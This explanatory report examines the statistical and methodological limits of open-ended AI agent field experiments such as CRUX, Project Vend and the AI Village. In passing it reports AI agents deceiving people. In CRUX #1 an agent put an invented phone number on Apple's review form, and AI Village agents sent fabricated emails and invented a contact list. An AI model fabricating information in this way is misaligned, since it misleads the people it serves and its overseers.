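# Methodological limits of open-ended agent field experiments

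## What are open-ended agent field experiments?

In an open-ended agent field experiment, researchers give an AI system a broad goal, such as running a shop, raising money for charity or publishing a phone app, and let it act for days or months among real people and services. Afterwards they use the record to work out what the system managed to do and where it went wrong. Such studies multiplied in 2025 and early 2026. Most consist of one attempt in surroundings that nobody fully controls, and the people who ran the attempt usually also write the report.

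Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) named this kind of work "open-world evaluation" in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. They define it as the study of an AI system on a few long, real-world tasks, which researchers judge mainly by closely reading what the system did. The category is slightly broader than field experiments because it also includes some long tasks in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with no live customers or outside services.

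### The parts of an experiment

Kapoor and colleagues started CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) to run such evaluations regularly. The first, CRUX #1, tested whether an AI system could build a simple iPhone app and get it through Apple's review into the App Store. The system succeeded, at a cost of about $1,000. The experiment is small enough to illustrate the basic terms.

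An *agent* is an AI model that can use tools and take actions in an environment to pursue a goal. The model in this experiment was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The *scaffold* is the software around the model: its prompts, tools, memory and the loop that repeatedly calls it. The team used a general-purpose scaffold, OpenClaw, which let the model use the command line and browser of a virtual Mac. They added a helper that woke the agent every five minutes to check for news from Apple. A *run* is one continuous attempt by one agent setup at one goal. In this run, the agent spent 45 minutes building and submitting a breathing-exercise app, then waited ten days for Apple's decision.

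The *log* is the full record of a run, including messages, tool calls, results, any available reasoning, timestamps and human inputs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) defines log analysis as covering an agent's inputs, execution and outputs, which is much more than the final result. In CRUX #1, for example, Apple approved the app, and only the log revealed that the agent had entered an invented phone number in the review form instead of asking the team for a real one.

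An *intervention* is any human action during a run that changes what the agent knows, can do or is doing. The CRUX team counted five. Four came from Apple's rules or from a crash of the scaffold. The team attributed the fifth to the agent, which could not find login credentials they had already supplied. A team member suggested reusing them, and the agent then came across a stored key that let it continue.

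This report will discuss two longer projects as often as this one. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, and the shop lost money. The second phase of *Project Vend* (2025) used newer models and better tools and added shops in New York and London, and weeks at a loss became rare.

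In the AI Village, which the group AI Digest has run since April 2025, several agents each have a computer and internet access, share a group chat, and receive a new goal every few weeks. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that by December 2025 the organisers had assigned 16 goals to 19 models. The agents had raised about $2,000 for charity, brought 23 people to an event in a park, and tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained fabricated claims.

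### Five dimensions

Kapoor and colleagues classify evaluations along five dimensions, and no single dimension determines whether an evaluation is an open-ended field experiment. The table below applies the five to three cases. SWE-bench is a benchmark, a fixed set of automatically scored tasks, in which agents fix bugs in existing software. For the C compiler, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had a team of Claude agents write the program from scratch. In Project Vend, an agent ran a real shop.

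| Dimension | SWE-bench | C compiler | Project Vend |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Openness:** are there live users, services or platforms? | No, a closed test environment | No, a sandbox | Yes, real customers and real money |
| **Complexity and duration:** would a person need days or weeks, over many dependent steps? | No, separate and fairly short problems | Yes, one large program over two weeks | Yes, weeks of connected decisions |
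| **Number of tasks:** one or a few, or a large suite? | A large suite | One | One |
| **Human intervention:** may people help with incidental obstacles? | No | Yes, the experimenter monitored the work | Yes, staff monitored the shop and sometimes stepped in |
| **Method of evaluation:** close reading of behaviour, or one aggregate score? | One score | Test results and a qualitative account | Business results and a qualitative account |

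The compiler experiment doesn't meet the openness criterion, but it still counts because it meets the other four. Project Vend was less open than the word "shop" suggests. Its customers were real, but in the first phase the agent's email tool could not reach the outside world, and Andon Labs staff played the wholesaler without telling the agent.

A task's category can also depend on how people score it. OpenAI designed GDPval, a set of long professional tasks, for human experts to grade, which makes it close to an open-world evaluation. But others commonly report results from a version graded by a language model, which works like an ordinary benchmark. Not every impressive use of an agent is an open-world evaluation, either. Anthropic used agents to look for security holes in the Firefox browser, mainly to get them fixed. Kapoor and colleagues count such work only if someone has systematically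 and publicly documented what the agent did.

### What the studies have in common

Kapoor and colleagues also surveyed ten studies from February 2025 to March 2026. The lengths, human roles and costs below are theirs.

| Study | Length | Human role | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Plays Pokemon (a video game) | Weeks | Setup only | Not disclosed |
| AI Village | Months | Setup only | About $50,000 a year |
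| Project Vend | Weeks | Monitoring | Not disclosed |
| Cursor's web browser | 1 week | Setup only | $10,000–50,000 |
| C compiler | 2 weeks | Monitoring | About $20,000 |
| Office tasks at Epoch, a research institute | Hours | Setup only | $20–200 a month |
| Design tool built with OpenAI's Codex | About 25 hours | Setup only | About $200 |
| vinext (a rewrite of the web framework Next.js) | About 1 week | Collaborative | About $1,100 |
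| Training a neural network to act as a computer | Hours to days | Mixed | $20–200 a month |
| Tuning the training of a small language model | Days | Collaborative | Under $100 |

The typical study in this group has a sample of one. Costs range from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars, and Kapoor and colleagues found no clear relation between a study's cost and the difficulty of its task. The figures vary partly because they cover different things: a monthly subscription, a bill for model usage, or a year's running costs.

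The survey's human-role column appears to understate human involvement in some studies. It labels half of them "setup only", which suggests that people prepared the environment and then left the agents alone. The AI Village has this label, but Tekofsky reports that humans chatted with the agents for the first months and that the organisers later stepped in when agents seemed to give up or hit technical problems they could not get past. Claude Plays Pokemon also has the label, but Kapoor and colleagues list it elsewhere in their paper among tasks with human intervention. They proposed the human-role dimension themselves, so the most likely reason for the inconsistency is that published reports seldom document human help well enough.

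Most of the reports come only from the people who ran the experiments. In four of the ten studies (the Pokemon game, Project Vend, the compiler and the design tool), the company that made the model, or one of its employees, ran the experiment or helped run it. This makes outside checks important, though it isn't evidence of distortion. Those checks are patchy. The engineer who built vinext at the web company Cloudflare reported that it covered 94% of Next.js; readers then found security limitations and pointed out that much of the work relied on existing software and test suites. For the design tool, the survey records no independent evaluation. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that almost every study lacks at least one of four things: a clear statement of what it measures, a record of interventions, public logs, or a joint account of cost and capability.

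### Why researchers run them anyway

The case for field experiments starts from dissatisfaction with benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues describe a scale with five levels: single questions with known answers, open-ended chat, agent benchmarks that record only whether the agent finished the task, agent benchmarks whose users also study the logs, and open-world evaluations. Each level takes more labour than the one before, and researchers tend to move up once models come close to the top score on the simpler tests.

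Benchmarks can overstate ability. Developers can optimise a model for any task specified precisely enough for a program to score. For example, Harbor, a leading platform for running evaluations, is also a platform for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Test questions also leak into training data. Kapoor and colleagues cite work showing that project maintainers would reject many SWE-bench solutions that pass the automatic tests.

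Benchmarks can understate ability too. An agent that could do a job may fail a benchmark task because of a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out), a request limit or a badly built menu. In a single long run, a person can clear the obstacle and let the agent continue. Benchmark tasks also have to be cheap enough to repeat, since nobody will run a $20,000 compiler project hundreds of times. Cheap tasks may never show the most an agent can do.

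Kapoor and colleagues mostly care about that upper limit. They argue that what an agent can do today with generous funding and some help may soon be possible for anyone, and that institutions would like to know early. They told Apple about CRUX #1 four weeks before publishing because spammers might use the same method to submit apps in bulk. Anthropic had a similar but more practical reason for the shop experiment. Andon Labs already had a simulated version of the shop, Vending-Bench, but Anthropic wanted the variety of unexpected situations that a simulation does not supply.

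Both arguments against benchmarks are sound, but they support field experiments less clearly. The compiler and vinext projects had extensive test suites to aim at, so they too were precisely specified tasks, only much larger. Whether a CAPTCHA is "incidental" depends on the claim being tested. It is reasonable to set aside a security prompt that only a human may approve when testing whether a model can fill in Apple's forms, but not when testing whether a spammer could flood the App Store with no human effort, because the prompt is one of the obstacles the spammer would face.

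### The charge that a sample of one is unscientific

Open-ended agent field experiments can be criticised as unscientific because each study typically has a sample of one, no two follow the same protocol, and nobody can cleanly reproduce the result. Kapoor and colleagues raise this criticism themselves and accept most of it. They write that the limitations are real and that "we do not claim they can be fully overcome". But they argue that the sample a study needs depends on its claim. Estimating an average takes many runs, while showing that something is possible takes only one. They add that open-world evaluations cannot cleanly rank models, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than runs of two different agents.

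The defence holds as long as researchers claim only that something can happen, but they find that hard. Tekofsky calls the AI Village an existence proof, not a controlled experiment, and warns readers to be cautious about generalising. Yet in the same report, Tekofsky writes that Claude agents led on nearly every goal and sorts each company's models by temperament, based on one persistent copy of each model.

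More runs would help, but they take a long time. In a later CRUX study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, six days and $3,000 in model credits. The papers' original authors reviewed the results and rejected both. A repeat on one of the papers with a different model and scaffold produced nearly all the same failures, so a single faulty setup is less likely to be the cause. The sample was still only two papers, because each one took experts days to review. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the researchers also concede that such work leaves them a lot of freedom in design and interpretation, and that their well-known position in the debate on self-improving AI could influence how they conduct it.

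### Three kinds of validity

A study can be weak in one respect and strong in another, so the word "unscientific" is too imprecise to be very useful. Researchers usually separate three questions.

*Internal validity* concerns whether the cause that researchers credit actually produced the result. In Project Vend, for example, the shop did better in the second phase, after Anthropic had changed the model, the instructions and the tools and had added other agents as colleagues. The phases were not clearly separated, because the team kept adjusting the setup throughout, and customers had begun to tire of pressing for discounts. Any of these changes could explain part of the improvement, and the sales figures alone cannot separate their effects.

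*Construct validity* is the extent to which a measure captures the ability it is supposed to capture. Kapoor and colleagues expect open-world evaluations to do better on this than benchmarks because their tasks are real or close to real, but realistic tasks do not guarantee the advantage. Carlini's compiler passed 99% of a demanding standard test suite and compiled the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, yet the first complaint on its public issue page was that it could not compile "hello world", a beginner's exercise that prints one line of text. The compiler is strong evidence that agents can work productively for two weeks on a well-specified task, but much weaker evidence that they can write software fit for other people to use. Readers who took it as evidence of usable software disagreed sharply with those who took it as evidence of sustained work.

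*External validity* is the extent to which a result would hold with other people, in other places, or at another time. The shop's first customers were employees of Anthropic, which made the agent running it, and by the company's account they immediately tried to make it misbehave. They talked it into discounts and started a craze for tungsten cubes, which it sold below cost. Workers in an ordinary office might have treated the agent more gently, but they might also have bought less once the novelty wore off, so it is hard to guess whether the shop would have done better or worse there. In the AI Village, the bias more likely favoured the agents, because the people who bought their merchandise and read their posts were often viewers who already followed the project.

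## What can a single run show?

In CRUX #1, the App Store experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 published its breathing-exercise app on its only full attempt, after two rehearsals that stopped before submission. A reader could draw at least four conclusions from that success:

- The agent can publish a simple app.
- It usually succeeds at this.
- It succeeds more often than some other agent would.
- It succeeds because of its model, rather than the scaffold, the ease of the task or luck.

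A single run can show that an agent is able to do something, provided the success was real and the report describes the help the agent had. The result covers only this model, in this scaffold, publishing this app with five interventions. It is an existence proof, which shows that a behaviour can happen but gives little evidence of how often. The same applies to bad behaviour. The agent's invented phone number proves that Opus 4.6 can make up contact details to complete a form, but not that it does so habitually, since the agent had asked for help when it lacked login credentials.

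A single run is weak evidence that an agent usually behaves a certain way. It cannot show that the agent does so more often than another agent, which would require results from both, or that it does so because of its model, which would require a comparison where only the model differs.

### From one result to a success rate

A single success or failure rules out very few possible success rates. Suppose every attempt has the same unknown probability of success, *p*, and attempts don't influence one another. After one success in one run, the exact 95% confidence interval for *p*, the range of rates reasonably compatible with the result, is 2.5% to 100%. After one failure, it is 0% to 97.5%.

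Repeated failures narrow the range of plausible success rates slowly. An agent with success rate *p* fails ten times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 26%. Ten straight failures therefore give a one-sided 95% upper limit of about 26%, so an agent that succeeds one time in five could easily produce them. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 299 consecutive failures, or roughly $300,000 at CRUX #1's cost of about $1,000 a run.

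A single result can matter a great deal when people's prior expectations differ widely, but confidence intervals don't show this because they are calculated without those expectations. Suppose one observer thinks the agent succeeds 80% of the time and another thinks 5%. A success is 16 times as probable if the first observer is right (0.80 ÷ 0.05), so someone who had considered the two views equally likely should now give the first a probability of 94%. If the two estimates are 80% and 95%, a success hardly helps to decide between them, because it is only 1.2 times as probable under the higher estimate.

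A single run is thus most informative when its result is surprising. CRUX #1 should have shifted the views of people who thought that Apple's forms and certificates would defeat any agent. A second success would shift them less. One success favours a true success rate of 80% over one of 5% by 16 to 1, but it doesn't show that the rate is near 80%. It also favours 30% over 5% by 6 to 1, and an agent with a 30% success rate fails most of the time.

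### At least once, or every time

Two standard measures cover repeated attempts. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all *k* succeed. If the attempts are independent and have the same success rate *p*, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^k equals *p*ᵏ. The table shows both for five attempts.

| True success rate | At least one of five succeeds (pass@5) | All five succeed (pass^5) |
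|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | Under 0.001% |
| 30% | 83% | 0.2% |
| 80% | Over 99.9% | 33% |
| 95% | Over 99.9% | 77% |

If runs are independent, an agent that succeeds 30% of the time has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs (pass@5), but only about a 0.2% chance of succeeding in all five (pass^5). Which measure matters depends on the consequences of failure. A spammer who submits five apps may be content if Apple accepts one, so pass@5 is the relevant figure. For a shopkeeper who needs five good weeks in a row, pass^5 is more relevant.

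Pass@k is also only useful if someone can recognise the successful attempt. A good test suite makes this easy for software, but for the research papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, picking the best of five attempts would have taken weeks of expert reviewing. When a team publishes one success without mentioning earlier failures, readers see a pass@k result without knowing *k*.

### How much repeated runs differ

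Open-ended field experiments rarely show how much results vary between repeated runs, but two recent studies measured this variation on shorter tasks.

In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 36 research and engineering tasks, such as improving a model or speeding up a program, each with a time limit of 2 to 12 hours. All the models worked in the same scaffold, Anthropic's Claude Code, and attempted every task three times, for a total of 756 runs. An automatic checker scored each result from 0 to 1 by comparing it with a deliberately weak starting version and an expert's solution.

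The strongest model's average score over three runs was 0.237 higher than the weakest model's. When the researchers counted only each model's best run on each task, the gap shrank to 0.122. They conclude that weaker models can often find competitive solutions but do so less consistently. Some of the shrinkage may occur because scores cannot exceed 1, which leaves a strong model less room to improve on its average.

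The scores of individual models show how easily a single run could mislead. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 0.663 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.652, a difference of 0.011. GPT-5.5's best runs averaged 0.772, which is 0.109 above its overall mean. If its scores were roughly normally distributed, the best of three runs would lie about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. This implies a typical standard deviation of about 0.13 between its runs on the same task, more than ten times the difference between the two models' averages. The models may differ by much more on particular tasks, but running each model once on one task would be a poor way to find out which has the higher average. On the four tasks that involved programming graphics processors, the top model also depended on the measure used, since Claude Opus 4.7 had the best average but GPT-5.5 had the best single runs.

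Pass-or-fail results have the same problem. Suppose one agent succeeds 60% of the time and another 40%, and each gets one run. Only the better agent succeeds in 36% of such comparisons, and only the worse agent in 16%. In the remaining 48%, both succeed or both fail. Picking the better agent with confidence takes far more runs than most field experiments can conduct.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, directly measured how pass-or-fail results vary between runs. They ran 15 models five times on each of 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing and work with files, and 26 tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. Where possible, they set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices, to zero. Results still varied, which the researchers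 attribute to sources such as tiny rounding differences and changing loads on AI companies' servers.

For each task they scored the consistency of the outcome as (2*p̂* − 1)², where *p̂* is the share of successful runs. Five identical results give 1, four successes out of five give 0.36, and an even split would give 0. An error in their preprint's formula gave a score of 0 to every task without unanimous results, so the preprint's figures for outcome consistency are best ignored. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* documents the correction.

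The models' corrected average consistency scores on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA range from 0.58 to 0.84. With five runs per task, an average consistency of *C* means that two runs of the same task have different outcomes with probability 5(1 − *C*)/8, which is between 10% and 26% for these models. GPT-5.5 has an accuracy of 62.8%, according to Princeton's *Agent* page, and a consistency of 0.60. Two of its runs on a randomly chosen GAIA task would therefore have different outcomes about a quarter of the time.

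An agent can be consistent without being competent. The least accurate agent on GAIA, at 12.9%, scored 0.84 for consistency, as high as any of the strong agents, because it failed so regularly. Better accuracy also doesn't bring an equal gain in consistency. On τ-bench, accuracy rose from 60.3% in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* to 79.5% in Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, but outcome consistency rose only from 0.795 to 0.829.

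Costs vary between runs as well. GPT-5.5's resource-consistency score of 0.61 on GAIA corresponds to a standard deviation of about half the mean in quantities such as cost and running time. CRUX #1 cost about $1,000 in its single run, and another run might have cost noticeably more or less.

Rabanser and colleagues allowed only ten minutes for a GAIA task and five for a τ-bench task. A field experiment lasts for days among people who respond to what the agent does, so small differences have more time to grow and the results probably vary more. The two benchmarks are weak evidence for this, since GPT-5.5 was much less consistent on GAIA's open-web tasks than in τ-bench's closed booking system.

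### Why a long run is not a large sample

A team that cannot afford to repeat a run might make it longer instead. A shop that trades for sixty days produces sixty daily profits, but these contain much less information than sixty independent observations because neighbouring days resemble each other. For example, a bad price stays in place until the agent changes it, and unsold stock remains on the shelf.

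Statisticians measure this resemblance with the lag-one correlation, ρ, the correlation between one day's figure and the next day's. In the simplest model, the correlation is ρ for neighbouring days, ρ² for days two apart, and so on. The *n* days then give about as much information on the run's mean as *n*(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent days. For sixty days and a correlation of 0.8, that is 60 × 0.2 ÷ 1.8, or about seven. A margin of error calculated as if all sixty days were independent would be a third of the correct width.

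Even those seven days' worth of information describe only the average profit of that one run. To predict how the same agent would do in a new run, a team also has to know how much runs differ from each other. Suppose the underlying average profit varies between runs with a standard deviation of $20, and daily profits vary around their run's average with a standard deviation of $50. The error in an estimate from one sixty-day run then has a variance of 20² + 50²/6.7, or about 775, which gives a standard error of $28. Extending the run to 600 days would shrink only the second term, and the standard error would fall to $21. Ten separate sixty-day runs, with the same total number of trading days, would reduce it to about $9. The $20 figure can't be estimated from a single run of any length, because measuring differences between runs takes at least two.

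Adding agents to a run doesn't remove this limitation if the agents talk to each other. In the AI Village, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people, the other agents accepted that it existed, and the group lost more than eight hours to the mistake. Several agents made the same error, but not independently, because they all got it from one source.

Tekofsky reports that a review of 109,000 summaries of the Village agents' reasoning found 64 cases, or about one per 1,700 summaries, in which an agent stated an intention to fabricate something and then did so. Even with so many summaries, this rate describes a few agents with particular histories, so it doesn't show how often new copies of the same models would fabricate things.

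### How memory makes a run depend on its past

Those histories matter because agents in long runs keep notes and act on them later. Tekofsky lists among the AI Village's limitations that it runs only one copy of each model, with one accumulated memory, and gives Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as an example. During a competition to sell merchandise, the agent repeatedly recorded interface errors in its memory, and these notes led it to treat its next misclick as another fault in the system. It spent most of two weeks failing to list a product because it kept clicking in the wrong place.

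Tekofsky asks whether a fresh copy of Gemini would have developed the same pattern. The early notes may have caused the later behaviour, in which case a luckier first day might have produced a competent shopkeeper. This would be *path dependence*, where the course of a run depends on earlier events. Alternatively, the model may tend to blame its tools, and every copy would develop the same pattern. The Village record fits both explanations. A team could distinguish between them by starting several copies with an empty memory and several others with Gemini's notes.

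Li and colleagues ran a similar comparison on their research tasks. Near the midpoint of a run, they took the agent's partly finished solution and had an agent continue from it, either with the full history or without the earlier conversation, notes and code comments. They then scored the next version each agent saved, on the 32 tasks where they could compare all the models.

Six of the seven models did better with their history, by 0.036 to 0.145 on the 0-to-1 scale. The exception, Kimi K2.7 Code, scored 0.013 lower on average, mainly because a few incomplete versions scored zero. History usually helped agents avoid known dead ends, but in some runs it led them to keep a wrong conclusion or a mediocre design. The comparison shows that two copies of a model working on identical code can perform differently because of what they remember, but it covers only the next saved version, so it can't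 show how far the final results would have diverged.

Memory can also change which model looks best. In another experiment, Li and colleagues had each model write down lessons from a finished task and then gave it those lessons before new tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro's average score rose by 0.093, Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell by 0.017, and the order of the models changed. On one new task, Claude Opus 4.7 spent six rounds applying a caching trick it had learned earlier, even though it only added work there.

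These results weaken the Village's comparisons between models. Claude Opus 4 won the merchandise competition with a profit of $126, against about $40 for its competitors, and a few extra orders could account for the difference. The Claude agents' lead across many goals is better evidence than any one contest, because luck in a single week can't explain it. But each agent carried its memory from goal to goal, so a useful or harmful habit from the spring could still affect its results in the winter.

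### The defence that only the best case matters

Kapoor and colleagues defend single runs as a way to show the most that agents can achieve, rather than their average performance. Variation between runs does not weaken this argument, because an agent that publishes an app once has shown that it can, even if it would fail the next nine times.

They also recognise that such a result can be incomplete. When success is unlikely, they write, one success may show that a task is feasible but give little information about a typical attempt. They recommend that researchers also report, where possible, the success rate for a given budget or pass@k for a large *k*.

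Budget matters even to someone who cares only about the upper limit. For example, how worried Apple should be about spammers depends on the cost of each accepted app. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the expected cost of a success is the cost of one run divided by the success rate. At $1,000 a run, a success rate between 2.5% and 100% means an expected cost between $40,000 and $1,000 per published app. The CRUX team expects that changes to the scaffold could cut the cost of a run by a factor of ten, because nearly all the money went on checking Apple's review queue. That would lower both figures, but the higher would still be 40 times the lower.

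The defence also applies only to successes. A success shows that the upper limit is at least that high, but a failure doesn't show that the limit is lower. An agent with a 30% success rate fails a single run 70% of the time and has a 17% chance of failing five in a row. An agent with a 10% success rate would need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

An agent can also fail because the setup keeps it from using an ability it has. Tekofsky notes that an agent able to send email through a direct software connection might struggle when it has to click through Gmail. Gemini's two weeks of misclicks are good evidence that this copy couldn't use that interface, but poor evidence that the model couldn't run a shop if it had another way to enter its products.

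A claim that an agent *cannot* do something therefore requires repeated failures, preferably with different scaffolds and enough budget, and some understanding of why the attempts failed. The study by Kirgis and colleagues partly meets this standard, because most of the failures recurred when the team repeated one task with a different model and scaffold. But the study included only three attempts. Even if all three had been failed repeats of one task by one agent, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate would be 63%.

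## What if the model, tools or surroundings change during the study?

Conditions rarely stay the same during a long field experiment. A better model comes out, the team repairs a tool that keeps failing, or customers lose interest. Each change is a possible *confound*, something that changed together with the factor under study and could explain the same result. Project Vend is a good example because separate accounts cover the shop before and after Anthropic and Andon Labs rebuilt it.

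### Project Vend before and after

In the first phase, a single agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran the shop. Anthropic told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, set prices at the checkout, talk to customers on office chat and ask people to restock the shelves.

The shop lost money, only partly because of the discounts and underpriced metal cubes. Anthropic reports that Claudius also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It raised a price in response to high demand only once. After an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, Claudius announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but went back to offering them within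 days. Anthropic thought many of these mistakes very likely came from a lack of scaffolding, and suggested stronger prompts, better search and software for keeping track of customers.

Phase two supplied all three and much else:

- **Models:** Claude Sonnet 4.0, and later Sonnet 4.5.
- **Instructions:** new prompts, including a procedure for checking prices and delivery times before making an offer.
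- **Tools:** customer-management software, an inventory system that always showed what Claudius had paid for each item, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and payment links for collecting money before ordering.
- **Colleagues:** a "CEO" agent called Seymour Cash, and a merchandise agent called Clothius.
- **Locations:** a second machine in San Francisco and shops in New York and London.

Anthropic writes that these changes "did make Claudius's shop more successful", but in a chart caption it writes only that they "seem to have" stabilised and eventually improved the business. The caption fits the data better, because so many changes overlapped.

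The profit figures also combine all the locations, which grew in number. Suppose each machine's weekly profit is roughly normally distributed, with a mean of $20 and a standard deviation of $50. One machine then loses money in about 34% of weeks. Four such machines, if their profits are unrelated, make a combined loss in only about 21% of weeks, although none of them has improved. Profits for each location would show how much of the fall in loss-making weeks came from expansion.

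### What the CEO agent did

Anthropic introduced a CEO, Seymour Cash, partly to stop Claudius from giving so much away. Afterwards, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. On those figures alone, the CEO looks like a success.

But Claudius also had to ask the CEO, Seymour, before treating customers leniently, and the record of those requests makes the success doubtful. Seymour refused more than 100 requests and approved about eight times as many, so it refused only about one in nine. If it had refused discounts at the same rate as other requests, its refusals would have cut them by about 11%. Discounts fell by more than that, so Seymour may have been much stricter about them than about other favours, Claudius may have stopped proposing them, or customers may have stopped asking. Better prompts and visible purchase costs could also have reduced discounts.

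Meanwhile, refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Whether the shop became less generous overall depends on the amounts, which the report does not give. If a shop went from 100 discounts of $2 and 10 refunds of $15 to 20 discounts and 30 refunds of the same size, its monthly cost would rise from $350 to $490 despite the 80% fall in discounts. Anthropic suspects that the business may have started to make money in spite of the CEO. That is a reasonable suspicion, but the data do not establish whether the CEO helped or hindered the business.

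The evidence is better for the new checking procedure, which Anthropic counts among its most effective changes. In phase one, Claudius tended to quote a low price and an optimistic delivery date immediately. Once the prompts made it research both, its prices rose and its delivery estimates grew longer. A researcher can trace the instruction, the search and the higher quote in a log, so it is quite credible that the procedure changed the quotes. It is harder to tell how much the procedure contributed to profit, since newer models might have checked more carefully anyway. The profits on tungsten cubes are also hard to attribute to one change. Clothius found a way to sell some of them at a profit, but this became much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine.

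### Measuring a change over time

Public health researchers often face the same problem, because a new law or vaccine reaches a whole population at once. Their usual method is the *interrupted time series*, which uses the trend before a change to estimate what would have happened without it. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, give the standard model:

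*Yₜ* = β₀ + β₁*T* + β₂*Xₜ* + β₃*TXₜ*

For a shop, *Yₜ* would be the profit in week *t*. *Xₜ* is 0 before the change and 1 after it. *T* is time, counted from the week of the change, as *The performance of interrupted time series designs* recommends, so that β₂ is the sudden jump at that point. β₀ is the level that the old trend had reached by then, β₁ is the slope before the change, and β₃ is the change in slope afterwards.

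The slope matters because a shop may already be improving. Suppose profit rises by $5 a week and the team installs a new model that has no effect. Average weekly profit in the ten weeks after the upgrade will still be $50 higher than in the ten weeks before. *How Do You Know Which Health Care Effectiveness Research You Can Trust?* describes the same mistake in national hospital safety programmes, which took credit for a fall in deaths that was already under way. Other countries then copied the programmes.

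A second change adds two more terms to the regression, β₄*X₂* + β₅*TX₂*. If both changes happen in the same week, *X₁* and *X₂* are identical in every row of the data, so the regression can estimate only the sums β₂ + β₄ and β₃ + β₅. If a new model and new customer software arrive together and weekly profit jumps by $100, the model may have added $100 and the software nothing, or the model may have added $150 while the software cost the shop $50. Both explanations fit the data equally well, and a longer run would not distinguish them.

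A short gap between the changes helps very little. Suppose weekly profits vary independently with a standard deviation of $100, there is no trend, and the team has ten weeks of data before the first change. With one week between the two changes, the standard error of the first change's estimated effect is about $105. With eight weeks it is about $47, which is still too large to detect most plausible improvements in an office fridge's takings. In practice, profits in neighbouring weeks are similar, which makes the true errors larger still.

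The worked example in Lopez Bernal and colleagues' tutorial had much better conditions than Project Vend. Italy banned smoking in public places on 10 January 2005. The researchers had 59 months of hospital data, with 600 to 1,100 acute coronary events a month, and they had reason to expect an immediate effect. They estimated a fall of 11%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 14%. Even then they had to consider that hospitals had been gradually adopting a new diagnostic test. Project Vend had far less data, no single date of change and many competing changes. *Effectiveness of brief interventions*, a systematic review of treatments for drug misuse, includes a checklist for such studies. One criterion is that the intervention was independent of other changes, which nearly everything in phase two fails to meet.

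### A changing cast in AI Village

AI Village has a better public record of its changes. AI Digest keeps a dated timeline, so readers can see how often a change coincided with something else.

| Date in 2025 | Change | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 15–24 April | GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | The charity fundraiser was in its third and fourth weeks |
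| 22–23 May | o4-mini replaced GPT-4.1, then left a day later as Claude Opus 4 joined | The agents were planning their event in the park |
| 18 July | Running time rose from two to three hours a day | A new goal began |
| 18 August | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 joined | A new goal began |
| 22 October | Running time rose from three to four hours a day | Claude Haiku 4.5 joined, two days into a goal |

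The first row weakens one of the Village's best-known results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised most of the roughly $2,000 for charity, but it was also the only one of the four agents present for all 38 days. Gemini 2.5 Pro arrived with about two weeks left. Sonnet may well have been the best fundraiser, but the extra time and being there when the campaign was new could also explain its lead.

The closing of the public chat is harder to date. In the early months any viewer could message the agents, and people used the chat to help, distract or trick them. Tekofsky writes that the organisers closed it midway through the merchandise contest, which began on 26 June and ended by mid-July. Binksmith, in *How the AI Village works*, says that it stayed open from April to August. The timeline gives exact dates for new agents and longer hours but has no entry for the chat. The date matters because Tekofsky's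 summary lists the contest's $200 in sales among things the agents did with the chat closed, and calls such achievements almost fully autonomous. By Tekofsky's own dates, viewers could still advise the agents for part of the contest.

The closure does less damage to comparisons between the contestants, since they all lost the chat on the same day. It would still matter if one had relied on viewers more than another.

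In 2026 the organisers set the charity goal again, with much stronger models and a similar number of hours. The agents raised $510, about a quarter of the earlier total. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes the fall mainly to lower public interest, because most of the first year's donations came from people following the project. The chat was closed the second time, and a fundraiser run by AI was no longer a novelty. The agents had also just spent a week on social networks for AI agents and aimed most of their promotion at other AIs, which were unlikely to donate. Changes in the surroundings evidently outweighed any gain in ability, so the Village's totals from different months are poor evidence of whether the models improved.

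### Changes that researchers do not make

Researchers usually reach a model over the internet, on servers that its developer controls, and the service can change without announcement. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports, for example, that a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong kind of server on 5 August 2025, which made some answers worse. A routine adjustment on 29 August increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. A separate fault corrupted some output from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 between 25 and 28 August, sometimes inserting Thai characters into English text.

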